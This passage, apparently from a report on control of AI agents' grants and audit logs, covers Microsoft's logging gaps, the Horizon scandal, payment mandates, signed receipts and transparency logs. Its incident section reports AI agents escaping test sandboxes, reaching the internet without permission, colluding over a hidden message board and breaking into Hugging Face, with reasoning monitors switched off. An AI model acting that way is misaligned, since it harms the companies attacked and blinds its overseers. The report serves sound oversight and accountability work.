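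If a loss does the same harm whether or not other firms are hit at the same time, the firms should choose the shared operator. But simultaneous losses may do more harm, because investigators are scarce and a firm can't get help from a competitor with the same problem. Suppose total harm grows with the square of the number of firms hit together, so that one loss does 1 unit of harm and ten do 100. Even if all of a year's separate thefts happened on one day, the average harm would be 10² + 9.9 ≈ 110 units, where 9.9 is the variance in the number of losses. The shared operator's average would be 0.005 × 1,000² = 5,000 units, about 45 times as much. To match the separate firms, it would have to cut its chance of a theft to about 0.011% per year.

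The squared growth in harm is an assumption. Harm could also grow more slowly than the number of victims, because a shared operator needs only one investigation and can cancel everyone's tokens at once, as happened with Drift. The 0.5% chance is also uncertain, because thieves have far more reason to attack a company that holds 1,000 firms' grants than to attack any one of those firms. If that pushed the chance above 1%, the shared operator would be worse even on average.

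An operator can reduce the worst case by dividing its customers into groups with separate keys and systems. With ten groups of 100 firms, each group facing the same 0.5% chance of theft, the expected number of exposed firms stays at five, but one theft exposes only 100. This works only if the groups are separate, since a single administrator's password that opens all ten would restore the original risk.

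### Logs that customers did not have

In 2023, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state got into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It had access to some accounts for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*.

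The State Department discovered the intrusion and contacted Microsoft, which then began investigating. According to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, the department saw suspicious activity on 15 June, and the next day one of its own detection rules, "Big Yellow Taxi", set off alarms. The rule analysed Microsoft's log entries for access to mailbox items. Microsoft supplied those entries only to customers with its premium audit product.

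A senior official at the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, told reporters that defenders could detect the intrusion because the first agency affected had premium logging, Federal News Network reported. A customer on a cheaper plan would not have had those log entries to search. Microsoft's pricing alone left these customers without that evidence, even though the company hadn't falsified or deleted any logs. After lawmakers rebuked the company, it agreed in July 2023 to offer the enhanced logging for free, according to CIO Dive.

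The case also shows that an operator's own log can be good evidence of a break-in. The State Department detected the intruders because it could read Microsoft's log entries and had staff who knew what to look for. It didn't need a log kept by anyone else, because Microsoft had no reason to hide the intruders' activity and the intruders hadn't removed the traces.

The fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot was different because the missing entries were never recorded, so customers couldn't get them even by paying. Normally, when Copilot summarised a file, the customer's audit log recorded that it had opened the file. But if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file in its summary, the log recorded no access. Zack Korman of the software company Pistachio noticed this in July 2025 while testing a product that relied on the log. Pistachio's *Copilot broke your audit log* stresses that this could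 happen by chance, so a company's log could be incomplete even if no employee had tried to avoid detection.

Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, reported the same problem a year before Korman found it. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 but did not tell the affected customers, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. The fix applied only to future entries. Without notice, a hospital that had used its log to check who had read a patient's file would have had no reason to doubt the results from before August. Even after learning about the fault, it could not have counted the missing entries without another record of Copilot's activity.

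Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, also had logging gaps. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs found that it didn't record four administrative actions that its documentation said it would. They reported this in September 2025 and confirmed a fix in October, but two of the four actions still weren't logged consistently afterward. None of this suggests that Microsoft intended to hide anything. In both products, people outside the company found the gaps by performing an action and checking whether the log recorded it. Customers can run the same test without access to the operator's software, but it covers only the actions they think to try.

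### The Post Office's Horizon records

The worst documented harm from one organisation's control of records involved an accounting system, not AI agents. Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, keeps the accounts of post office branches in the United Kingdom. From 2000 to 2013, the Post Office relied on Horizon data to prosecute people who ran or worked in branches in England and Wales. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) explains that prosecutors used the data to prove both that money was really missing and that only theft, fraud or false accounting by the accused could explain the loss.

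The Post Office's Horizon system could produce false shortfalls. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that a number of senior and less senior employees knew, or should have known, that the system was capable of error. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to his report, as quoted by The Post Office Project. About 1,000 people faced prosecution and only 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction, according to City A.M.'s *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

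The Post Office supplied the evidence, made the accusation and, in England and Wales, brought the prosecution. A postmaster could see that the figures on the screen didn't match the cash in the till, but had little way to find out why. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine the system properly, and admitting that the system made errors would have endangered earlier convictions as well as the current case.

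Something similar could happen with an agent's log, though probably not on the same scale. If a software fault attached Dana's name to an approval she never gave, her employer would hold both the log and the code that wrote the entry. She would be better off than the postmasters in one respect, because the booking site has its own record of the sale. But that record might confirm only that the assistant bought the ticket.

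A central record can be fair when the people it affects can challenge it. Banks keep the main record of their customers' accounts, and customers successfully dispute entries every day. Customers have their own statements, regulators oversee the banks, and payment law often requires the bank to prove its case. The Post Office's Horizon accounts became dangerous when prosecutors treated them as proof and the accused had no practical way to test them.

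### Who noticed the incidents of 2026, and who disclosed them

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the two companies held different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) make it possible to reconstruct who knew what:

- Late May: a team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board.
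- 5 July: OpenAI opened a security investigation after an outage. The people in charge didn't know that agents were using a message board to communicate.
- Mid-July: Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems and began to contain it.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model or whose.
- 19 July: a security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it linked its agents to Hugging Face.
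- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its full technical report.

Because Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 events, it could act and warn others before OpenAI knew what had happened. But it couldn't tell from that log who had sent the agents or why. The public had to wait for OpenAI to explain that, and OpenAI was both the source of the problem and the holder of the records. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details and that the company gave no timetable. A few days later, according to Fortune, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its announcement.

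OpenAI's delay meant that important facts came out late, though it had a fair reason to take time. It was still reviewing the incident with outside advisers, and an early account might have been wrong. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had found the unusual activity internally, but it did not mention the warning signs from May. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported on 10 August that staff had failed to notice the agents' collusion for weeks. OpenAI added in its August account that one team had seen some of the activity in late May, and it conceded that early signals should have prompted a faster response.

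OpenAI also decides which of its own tests to monitor. It has a system that reads models' reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, but the system wasn't running on these tests, and no outsider could have known that. OpenAI estimates that the version it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

Hugging Face also had trouble analysing its own log. It first sent the records to AI models hosted by other companies, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran a downloadable model on its own computers. A victim can therefore hold a complete record and still depend on a model vendor's rules to analyse it quickly.

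Nobody outside Anthropic warned it about its incidents. The company began reviewing its tests only after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that within two days it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, and neither had Irregular, the outside company whose test environments Anthropic had used.

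For about three months, Anthropic had records of an attack on a real company that nobody had recognised as one. Even an accurate, detailed log is of little use until someone checks it for the right thing. But Anthropic could search so many runs so quickly because it had the transcripts itself. If each testing partner had kept its transcripts in its own format, the review would probably have taken much longer, and some partners might have declined to take part.

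Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that there were three incidents. The company voluntarily reported conduct that embarrassed it, which is a good reason to believe it. But its search could have missed an incident, and victims can't report one they never detected. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, about giving it access to all the transcripts for a review, which would test the claim more directly. The European Commission, which is reportedly preparing to investigate both companies, will also depend heavily on their records.

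An outside tester can avoid part of this problem by running the agents itself. In August, a UK safety evaluation found that agents based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). Neither company controlled whether the public learned of the result. But the evaluator could not see what the companies' agents did outside its own tests.

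Human attackers misused one of Binance's own AI tools when they stole from the cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report. Binance detected a first infection in June, replaced the affected engineer's computer and reset his credentials. But the attackers had already learned about his colleagues, and they later compromised another engineer. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and the AI tool to take control of two developers' systems. On 29 October they stole about $6.3 billion.

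Public blockchains, which anyone can read, recorded the transfers in this theft. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reported two days later that TRM Labs, an outside firm, had traced $6.36 billion across ten blockchains. At that point Binance had not established how the attackers got in. Other firms published different totals, so even a public record did not settle which transfers belonged to the theft.

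The blockchains did not record what the AI tool had done, who had permitted it or whether Binance had ignored a warning. The public account of those matters comes from Binance's own report, published on 3 November. A company in Binance's position has reason to emphasise the attackers' skill over its own mistakes, and outsiders have no second record of the tool's actions to check its account against. Binance reported that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. The public blockchain record probably helped, since other exchanges can stop stolen money only if they recognise it.

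### Exclusion, surveillance and lock-in

The exclusion of rivals, surveillance and lock-in can occur separately, and the evidence for each is different, though critics often present them as one danger called "concentration". An operator could treat every competitor fairly and still read its users' records. Another could encrypt everything so that it can't read the records, but make it very difficult for users to leave.

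The clearest recent example of exclusion is Amazon's efforts to keep out Meta's and Perplexity's agents, but Amazon was protecting its own store. The more serious prediction is that a company that manages access for many others, such as an identity vendor or a network like Cloudflare, will use that position against competing agents. Microsoft has the opportunity and the incentive because it supplies agents and also manages its competitors' agents, but this is not evidence that it has done so.

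The concern about surveillance rests on similar reasoning. Agents' records clearly contain enough to profile people, and an operator can often read them. Kapoor and colleagues predict that platforms will use what they learn to steer spending. The history of online advertising makes this plausible, but for agents it is still a forecast. Such steering would also be hard to confirm from outside, because Dana can't easily tell whether her assistant recommended an airline for its low fare or for the commission it pays.

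Employers' use of logs to monitor staff is a more immediate concern because employers can do it openly, but the incidents above don't show whether many of them use agents' logs this way.

Microsoft's audit logs provide indirect evidence of lock-in. Only Microsoft could observe who had read its customers' email, so customers who wanted that record couldn't buy it from a competitor. They could pay for the premium plan, do without the log or move all their email elsewhere. An operator that holds the only log of a firm's agents could charge for it in the same way. Microsoft's reversal shows that lawmakers can restrain such pricing, but it came only after a foreign government had read officials' email.

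South noted that agent identity products have limited compatibility, which also suggests a risk of lock-in. Evidence is missing on what happens when customers try to leave. A study could ask firms to move their agents to another operator and measure how much work the move takes, which permissions they have to reissue and how much of the old log they can still use. Lock-in is a well-supported concern, but without figures like these, nobody can say how large it is.

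### When nobody has the whole picture

Scattered control has its own failures, and they can last longer because nobody is responsible for finding them. Suppose a sales manager connects an agent to the customer database before a trade fair and then leaves the firm. The agent keeps renewing its token and copying new contacts into a spreadsheet that nobody reads. This is an orphaned agent, one that still has working access but no longer has anyone responsible for it. If each department issues its own grants, no list contains this agent, and the staff who close the manager's accounts won't know it exists.

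Even a colleague who finds an orphaned agent may hesitate to switch it off, because nobody remembers what depends on it. Someone who stole its token could then use it for months without interrupting anyone's work. Orphaned agents are hard to count because firms that know about them can remove them. But the conditions that create them are common, since many organisations still run agents on shared keys.

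A central system deals with this much better, as PayPal's gateway did with the vendor keys that had spread through its applications.

Using many specialist vendors doesn't necessarily help either. If a firm divides its access equally among ten vendors, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. Each theft exposes only a tenth of the firm's access, so the expected loss is the same as with one vendor that has a 0.5% chance. Thefts are smaller but more frequent, and the firm has ten suppliers to check and ten kinds of log to search.

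After the Drift thefts, Google advised customers to review every outside product connected to Drift, replace the credentials and investigate each connected system. A firm without a complete list of the access it had granted had to ask its departments what they had connected before it could start, while the stolen credentials might still work.

Separate logs can also leave each party with records too incomplete to understand on their own. In the deployment that Hou and colleagues followed, the gateway had missed nearly all of the agents' requests to models, so an investigator also needed the agents' own records. Without a shared ID for each task, investigators must match entries by comparing times and contents by hand, and the clocks may not be synchronized.

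The team that saw the signs in May and the people who handled the July outage both worked for OpenAI, which could have searched all the records. But they didn't combine what they knew, because nobody had clear instructions on when to pass on a warning. OpenAI has since written stricter rules for escalating warnings. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

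Hugging Face's independent log revealed the intrusion, but because the records were separate, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could connect the events on its own systems with those on the other's for several days. A shared identifier would solve this for an ordinary errand like Dana's, in which the assistant has no reason to hide. But an agent that has escaped from a test is unlikely to present one, so investigators would still have to contact each other and compare their records.

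## Signed permissions, receipts and public logs as checks on an operator

Suppose one company supplies Dana's assistant, runs the authorization server and keeps the log. If the assistant buys a €900 ticket, the company could add a record that she approved €900, even if she hadn't. Faking her approval would be much harder if every approval needed a signature from a key the company doesn't hold, and if the booking site signed its own record of the order. Public logs could then make it hard to alter those records later without outsiders noticing.

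### A permission for one purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on ordinary software rather than language models for its checks. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every language model as a potential attacker, because AP2's designers see no feasible way to stop hostile text from steering an agent. In the current version, "open" mandates state a buyer's limits and "closed" mandates authorise one particular purchase. These replace the original design's Intent and Cart Mandates.

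If Dana wants the assistant to buy a ticket while she is in a meeting, the purchase might go as follows:

1. The assistant drafts an open mandate that allows up to €400, names the permitted booking sites and expires that evening.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows Dana these limits. She confirms with her fingerprint, and the software signs the mandate with her key.
3. The assistant chooses a €380 ticket, and the booking site sends it a signed offer.
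4. The assistant signs a closed mandate, which contains the hashes of the offer and of Dana's open mandate.
5. The booking site checks that the mandates match its offer and allow that ticket. The company that holds Dana's card details checks the amount and the payee before it releases a payment token.
6. The booking site and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the assistant tried to buy a €900 ticket instead, the company that holds Dana's card details would see her signed limit and refuse. If the operator raised the mandate's limit from €400 to €900, Dana's signature would no longer match. Nobody can use the closed mandate for a different ticket, because that ticket's offer has a different hash. A thief who copies the open mandate can't use it, because it contains the assistant's public key and only the assistant has the matching private key.

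AP2's built-in limit on goods lists acceptable product numbers, which works better for a pair of shoes than for "any morning flight on a day without meetings". Developers can define other kinds of limit, but a site that doesn't recognise one must treat it as unmet. The site can then ask Dana to approve the purchase herself, which is safe but doesn't help much while she is in a meeting.

A mandate is also evidence that someone may need months later, so UCP (2026), a companion standard for communication between agents and shops, prescribes one exact way to write out the data before hashing it. Otherwise, two programs could store the same mandate with its fields in a different order and compute different hashes, making a genuine record look altered.

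### When the operator holds the signing key

All of this depends on whose key signs the open mandate. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer vouches for a credential that Dana controls, and her wallet software signs with it. In the other, which AP2 calls "Trusted Agent Provider", the agent vendor shows her the limits, records her consent and signs with its own key. A shop then has proof that the vendor reported her consent, but no signature from Dana.

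The vendor's signature still protects Dana from a manipulated agent, because the vendor must keep the key out of the agent's reach, but it doesn't protect her from a dishonest vendor. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows one company to play all five roles in a purchase, including those of the agent, the shop and the consent screen. The operator of a product that supports AP2 may therefore be able to invent a customer's approval. Vendors have a practical reason to choose this arrangement, since their customers don't need to obtain a credential first.

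A mandate doesn't record how often it has been used, even if Dana signed it herself. A manipulated assistant could buy a €380 ticket at each of two sites, and each purchase would be within her €400 limit. AP2 forbids an agent to present the mandate again until a signed receipt shows that the earlier attempt failed, but compliance depends on the agent vendor's own software. Payment companies may reject duplicates, although AP2 doesn't require them to. To enforce a limit on total spending, someone must be able to see every purchase.

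Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, give that job to a central system. They are executives of ChainIT, an identity company, and their design covers payments by people as well as agents. It computes a hash of the exact payment, known as a digest. In shortened form:

d = H(payer ‖ payee ‖ destination ‖ amount ‖ currency ‖ … ‖ expiry)

A person who approves the payment approves this digest. The system sets the money aside from the agent's budget and issues a single-use credential that expires within seconds or minutes. Just before the payment goes out, separate software at the bank or payment service recomputes the digest from the actual instruction. If someone has changed the supplier's account number since the approval, the digests differ and the payment stops.

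One example is a procurement agent that may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month with approved vendors. Late in the month, with $5,000 left, it proposes two $4,000 payments at once. The system reserves money for one request at a time, so it refuses one of them. If it only checked the balance, both would appear affordable. For a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, the finance director and a second person must approve the same digest, and their approval doesn't raise the agent's own limit.

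This controls the total better than AP2 does, but the company using it has to trust ChainIT, which issues the credentials. The remaining risks Blackburn and colleagues list include a compromise of ChainIT's issuing systems and approvers who fall for a fraudulent invoice. They describe an architecture but report no tests of it.

AP2 has more backing. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards, according to its announcement, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. PYMNTS reported in April 2026 that a FIDO working group would develop it further along with a similar framework from Mastercard. Dock, which sells credential software, offers a service that issues AP2 mandates. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is working on a way for shops, banks and card networks to see what a customer authorised, according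 to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

It is unclear how many real purchases, if any, have relied on a mandate. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

### Receipts from the services an agent calls

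A mandate doesn't record what the assistant did with it. AP2's receipts record this for purchases, but the shop sends its receipt to the shopping agent, so the agent's vendor could withhold it from her. The payment receipt is harder to hide because the company that holds her card details also gets a copy.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes receipts for every kind of request, in a protocol called Sello. The service that receives the request signs what it observed, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a transparency log, a public log to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody can remove them unnoticed. Simplified, a receipt is:

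receipt = Sign(sk_service, Encrypt(pk_owner, body))

The receipt's body contains the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the request and the reply. Only the booking site has sk_service, its private signing key, so neither the assistant nor its operator can forge or change the site's receipts. The site encrypts the body with pk_owner, Dana's public key. Only her private key can decrypt it, so the log's operator can't read it.

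The booking site also has to verify that pk_owner belongs to Dana. If the assistant could supply the key, a compromised assistant could supply an attacker's, and Dana couldn't read the receipts. Sello therefore puts her key inside the access token, which the authorization server signs, so the assistant can't replace the key without invalidating the token.

To find her receipts, Dana computes the hash of the token and searches the log for entries labelled with that hash. Her software then checks that each entry is in the log, looks up the booking site's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the body. On a laptop with a simulated log, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt is less than half a kilobyte, so receipts need too little computing time and storage to justify a service refusing to issue them.

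The receipt may give Dana less information than she needs, because she can't read a price from a hash. If she has the text of the order, she can check that it matches the hash. Otherwise, she depends on the site to include the price in an optional field, which would matter most in a dispute over whether the price was €400 or €900.

Sello also protects her less if the operator runs the authorization server. The operator could then put its own encryption key in a token, and the booking site would encrypt the receipts for the operator instead of for her. The operator could also issue a second token without telling her. Without that token's hash to search for, she might never find its receipts in the public log. The design works best when an organisation independent of the operator issues the tokens and gives her a copy of each.

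A thief who steals the booking site's signing key can forge receipts with any date. Sello therefore uses the time the log added the entry, rather than the date on the receipt, to determine whether a revoked key was still valid. This rejects forgeries logged after the site revokes its key, but still accepts those logged between the theft and the revocation.

Figuera compared Sello with seven similar projects and found that none combined signing by the called service, encryption for the owner, a public log and a way for the owner to search it. In most of them, the agent or software on the operator's side does the signing. The comparison may be unfair to one project, Signet. In the table, Figuera lists Signet's receipts as not signed by the called service, but according to the text, Signet's tool servers sign responses with their own keys.

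### What certificate authorities taught browsers

Transparency logs were a response to an earlier problem with certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates for websites. When Dana visits her bank's website, her browser checks a certificate that links the site's name to its public key. Browsers trust dozens of certificate authorities, and before these logs, any one of them could issue a certificate for almost any site without the site's owner finding out.

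In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to intercept traffic to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but didn't disclose it. The public learned of it in late August, after a user in Iran reported a browser warning. Earlier that year, an attacker had obtained nine false certificates through a partner of Comodo, a much larger authority.

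Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as a specification in 2013. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it. Website owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested. A false certificate may still work for a while, but its issuer can't easily keep it secret.

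In 2015, Google found in the public logs that Symantec, a certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Within a few minutes, Google found more in the logs that Symantec's review had missed. Symantec then admitted to another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

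Certificate authorities had little choice about logging their certificates publicly. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued public certificates that lack signed commitments from log operators to publish them, and websites need certificates that Chrome accepts. Booking sites could similarly refuse any agent's grant that came without proof that it was in a public log. An operator could then no longer use a secret grant at those sites. The log entry could be a hash of the grant, so that the public wouldn't learn where Dana was flying.

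### How a hash tree exposes changes

A transparency log arranges its entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. With four entries, e₁ to e₄, and hᵢ = H(eᵢ):

root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

Suppose e₃ is Dana's receipt. To prove that it is in the log, the log's operator sends her h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). She computes h₃ herself, combines it with the other two and checks that the result equals the root. If anyone had changed her receipt, the two would differ. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log differs from the older one only by added entries.

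A proof for one receipt doesn't show that Dana received all of them. If the log holds 20 of her receipts and its operator sends her only ten, all ten pass every check. Figuera suggests three remedies: the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, Dana could download the whole log and search it herself, or services could send each receipt to several logs. Sello doesn't have any of these built in yet. Its reference log, Sigstore's Rekor, may not support searches by token hash without extra software.

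### The arithmetic of witnesses

A dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the log. It might show Dana a tree that contains the receipt for her €380 ticket and show her employer a tree without it. Each tree would have a valid root, so Dana and her employer would not notice the difference unless they compared roots.

Independent organisations called witnesses make that comparison for them. Each witness remembers the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after checking that the new tree extends the old one. Dana's software accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Figuera traces the idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol in which a diverse group of witnesses must sign a statement before anyone relies on it.

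Suppose a log has five witnesses and a root needs three signatures. Two conflicting histories would need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. If a root needs four signatures, two histories need eight, so at least three witnesses must have signed both. In general, when k of n witnesses must sign, the minimum overlap is 2k − n, or zero if negative.

| Signatures required | Witnesses that must sign both histories | Witnesses that can be offline |
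|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |

An honest witness never signs two conflicting histories of the same log. If there are five witnesses and a root needs three signatures, a log operator has to corrupt only one witness to deceive people, provided it can show one history to two of the other witnesses and a different history to the remaining two. If a root needs four signatures, the operator has to corrupt three witnesses, but the log can't publish an accepted root when two are offline. Requiring five signatures from seven witnesses is a better compromise, since the operator still has to corrupt three and the log still works with two offline.

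This arithmetic assumes that the witnesses are independent and that everyone uses the same list. Three witnesses run by the same company count as one, because a single decision can corrupt all three. If the log's operator can persuade Dana and her employer to use different lists, it may not need any witness to sign both versions of the log. Witnesses also don't check whether entries are true, so they would sign the root of a log full of false receipts as long as nobody had removed any.

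### Anchoring a log on a blockchain

A public blockchain can do much of what the witnesses do, because thousands of computers keep the same history. Bindschaedler and colleagues' flight recorder groups an agent's log entries into batches, computes a hash tree for each batch and writes a single 32-byte hash to the blockchain. Each hash also covers the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a gap. The operator keeps the log entries.

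In the tests, a plain hash chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. A hash tree for each batch fixed this. Only the blockchain exposed an operator that had kept two complete versions of its log.

The cost depends on which blockchain the operator uses and how often it writes to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network and estimated the price of anchoring 100,000 entries. They assumed one entry per second, typical fees and a price of $2,500 for ether, the currency used to pay Ethereum's fees. The cheaper option is a "layer 2" network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in bulk.

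| Entries per batch | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer 2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The time between anchors matters because an attacker who takes over the system can still rewrite any entries it hasn't yet anchored. At layer 2 prices, an operator has little financial reason to wait long between anchors. Recording was fast, with a median of about 48 microseconds per entry, although each entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272.

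Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain suits organisations that never agreed on a neutral log before their dispute began. This is its main advantage over a transparency log, but some prior agreement is still necessary because the operator has to publish which blockchain account is its own, or it could later point to a different one. The researchers didn't test a transparency log, so their comparison is theoretical.

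The design handles privacy well when the operator cooperates. Each entry has its own encryption key, so an employer could give Karim's lawyer the keys to the entries about his application without exposing 1,999 other applicants. If the employer refuses or has deleted the entries, the blockchain proves only that a log existed.

### Actions that leave no receipt, and other gaps

If Dana's assistant sends her calendar to a website that doesn't issue receipts, the public log has no record of it. She can't tell whether the assistant was idle or was active on sites like that one. Figuera suggests that a few designated services could send regular "heartbeat" receipts during a task, so that a gap would be suspicious. But an operator could block the heartbeats as well, and they wouldn't show what the assistant did on other sites.

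Dana could also compare receipts with the assistant's own log, much as the experiments on coding agents compared a harness's record with an outside ledger. A purchase at a participating site that appears in only the receipts or only the log would need investigating.

The comparison fails if the service and the operator collude. A booking site could charge Dana €900, sign a false receipt for €400 and split the extra €500 with the assistant's operator. A purchase normally involves a bank too, so Dana could catch this from her bank statement. Collusion would be harder to catch if the action involved only one service, such as reading a file. When a shop sells through its own agent, the same company signs the receipt and runs the agent, so it could falsify the record without an agreement with anyone else.

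A dishonest service could also issue the same receipt twice, making one action look like two. Dana's software ignores copies that match in every important field and have the same time to the second. It accepts a copy with a later time, although Sello flags it as unusual.

Encryption hides a receipt's contents, but anyone can still read its label, which includes the service that signed it, the time the log added it and the token hash. If an assistant used one token for several services, anyone could see from the public log that the same unnamed person had contacted all of them. Using a separate token for each service prevents this, but anyone who has a copy of a token can still look up its receipts. Figuera mentions a technique that would let Dana search the log without revealing what she is looking for, but it requires significant computation and would leave the labels public.

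If Dana loses her private key, she can never read her earlier receipts again, because Sello has no recovery method. A company could keep a spare key for her, but it could then see everything the assistant did.

Karim has a different problem, because the receipts about his application belong to the employer, which owns the recruitment agent and holds the only key that can open them. Figuera proposes that services could also encrypt a receipt for a regulator, so that an investigator could read it without the employer's help, but nobody has built this yet.

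### Why a service would issue receipts

Sello had no users when Figuera published the draft in May 2026. Asked why any service would issue Sello receipts, Figuera answers, "they wouldn't." No law requires receipts, customers aren't asking for them, and they can hurt the service that signs them. If a booking site charged Dana the wrong price, for example, its receipt would be evidence of the error.

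Figuera hopes regulation could change this and suggests the EU AI Act's logging rules as a starting point. But those rules bind the companies that supply and deploy high-risk AI systems, not the services that agents call. Legislators would have to create a new duty for these services and decide whether it applied to a one-person shop as well as to Amazon.

Payment systems look more promising. If a site had to issue a receipt before it could collect its money, it would issue one. AP2 already comes close. It requires a signed receipt for each purchase, and in return the shop gets a mandate it can produce if a customer denies having ordered a ticket. Tying receipts to payment wouldn't help with actions that involve no payment, such as reading Dana's email or rejecting Karim.

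Services might also charge more if issuing receipts made customers trust them more. This is likely to work mainly with large companies, because few people would pay extra for a record they hope never to need. A bank that sends thousands of agents to the same supplier could demand receipts in its contract, but Dana doesn't have that bargaining power with an airline.

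## Separate roles, outside audit and the freedom to switch operators

Few services issue receipts yet, but a company can already divide control over its agents among people who check one another. Accountants call this separation of duties, and most companies use it when they pay bills.

### From paying invoices to running agents

Four people typically handle a payment. A clerk enters a supplier's invoice for €12,000, a manager approves it, a treasury employee releases the money, and a fourth employee later compares the company's accounts with the bank statement. A clerk who invents a supplier can't pay it. The treasury employee can't secretly pay a friend, because the bank statement would show a payment that nobody had approved. As Zhao notes, companies also record the approval independently, so whoever makes the payment can't fabricate the approval.

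The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after it let one employee hold two of these roles. Nick Leeson ran its trading in Singapore and also supervised the office that settled and recorded the trades. He hid his losses in an error account until they exceeded £800 million, more than the bank could cover. In 1994, the bank's internal auditors had warned about his double role.

For AI agents, issuing a grant is like the manager's approval, the gateway is like the treasury department, and the audit trail is like the accounts. Someone who controls both the grants and the audit trail can give an agent improper access and then delete the entry, while someone who controls both the gateway and the audit trail can let a forbidden request through without recording it. Letting one party issue grants and run the gateway is less dangerous if an independent audit trail records each change and someone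 reads it.

Writing the checks as a separate program isn't enough. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that checks inside an agent's own process are weak because the same team modifies them "under the same pressure". If a sales agent has to launch on Friday and a check keeps blocking it, the team can loosen the check.

Agents also need separate roles. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, an agent can grant access to agents it creates but never to itself. Jing (2026) warns in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* that separating roles fails if agents can approve one another's requests. A person or a fixed rule therefore has to make the final decision.

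A shared manager can undo the separation between teams by ordering them all to cooperate in a cover-up. In an invented example, hiding a violation requires three teams to cooperate, and each would do so 10% of the time. If they decide independently, all three cooperate in 0.1³, or 0.1%, of cases. If they share a manager who would order a cover-up 5% of the time, each team would obey that order 80% of the time, and they otherwise decide independently, the chance rises to 0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.1³, or about 2.7%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the manager's orders.

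### One team, several teams or several companies

A firm could give all the roles to one team, divide them among teams, or use other companies for some of them. For example, it might issue the grants itself, buy the gateway from an identity vendor and pay another company to keep the log.

| What goes wrong | One team | Separate teams in one firm | Separate companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's team hides an email sent without a grant | Probably stays hidden | The gateway team's log shows it to managers | The outside log shows it to managers, and to clients with a right to see it |
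| Senior managers order the deletion of evidence | Easy to hide | Hidden unless an employee refuses or reports it | The outside company's copy survives |
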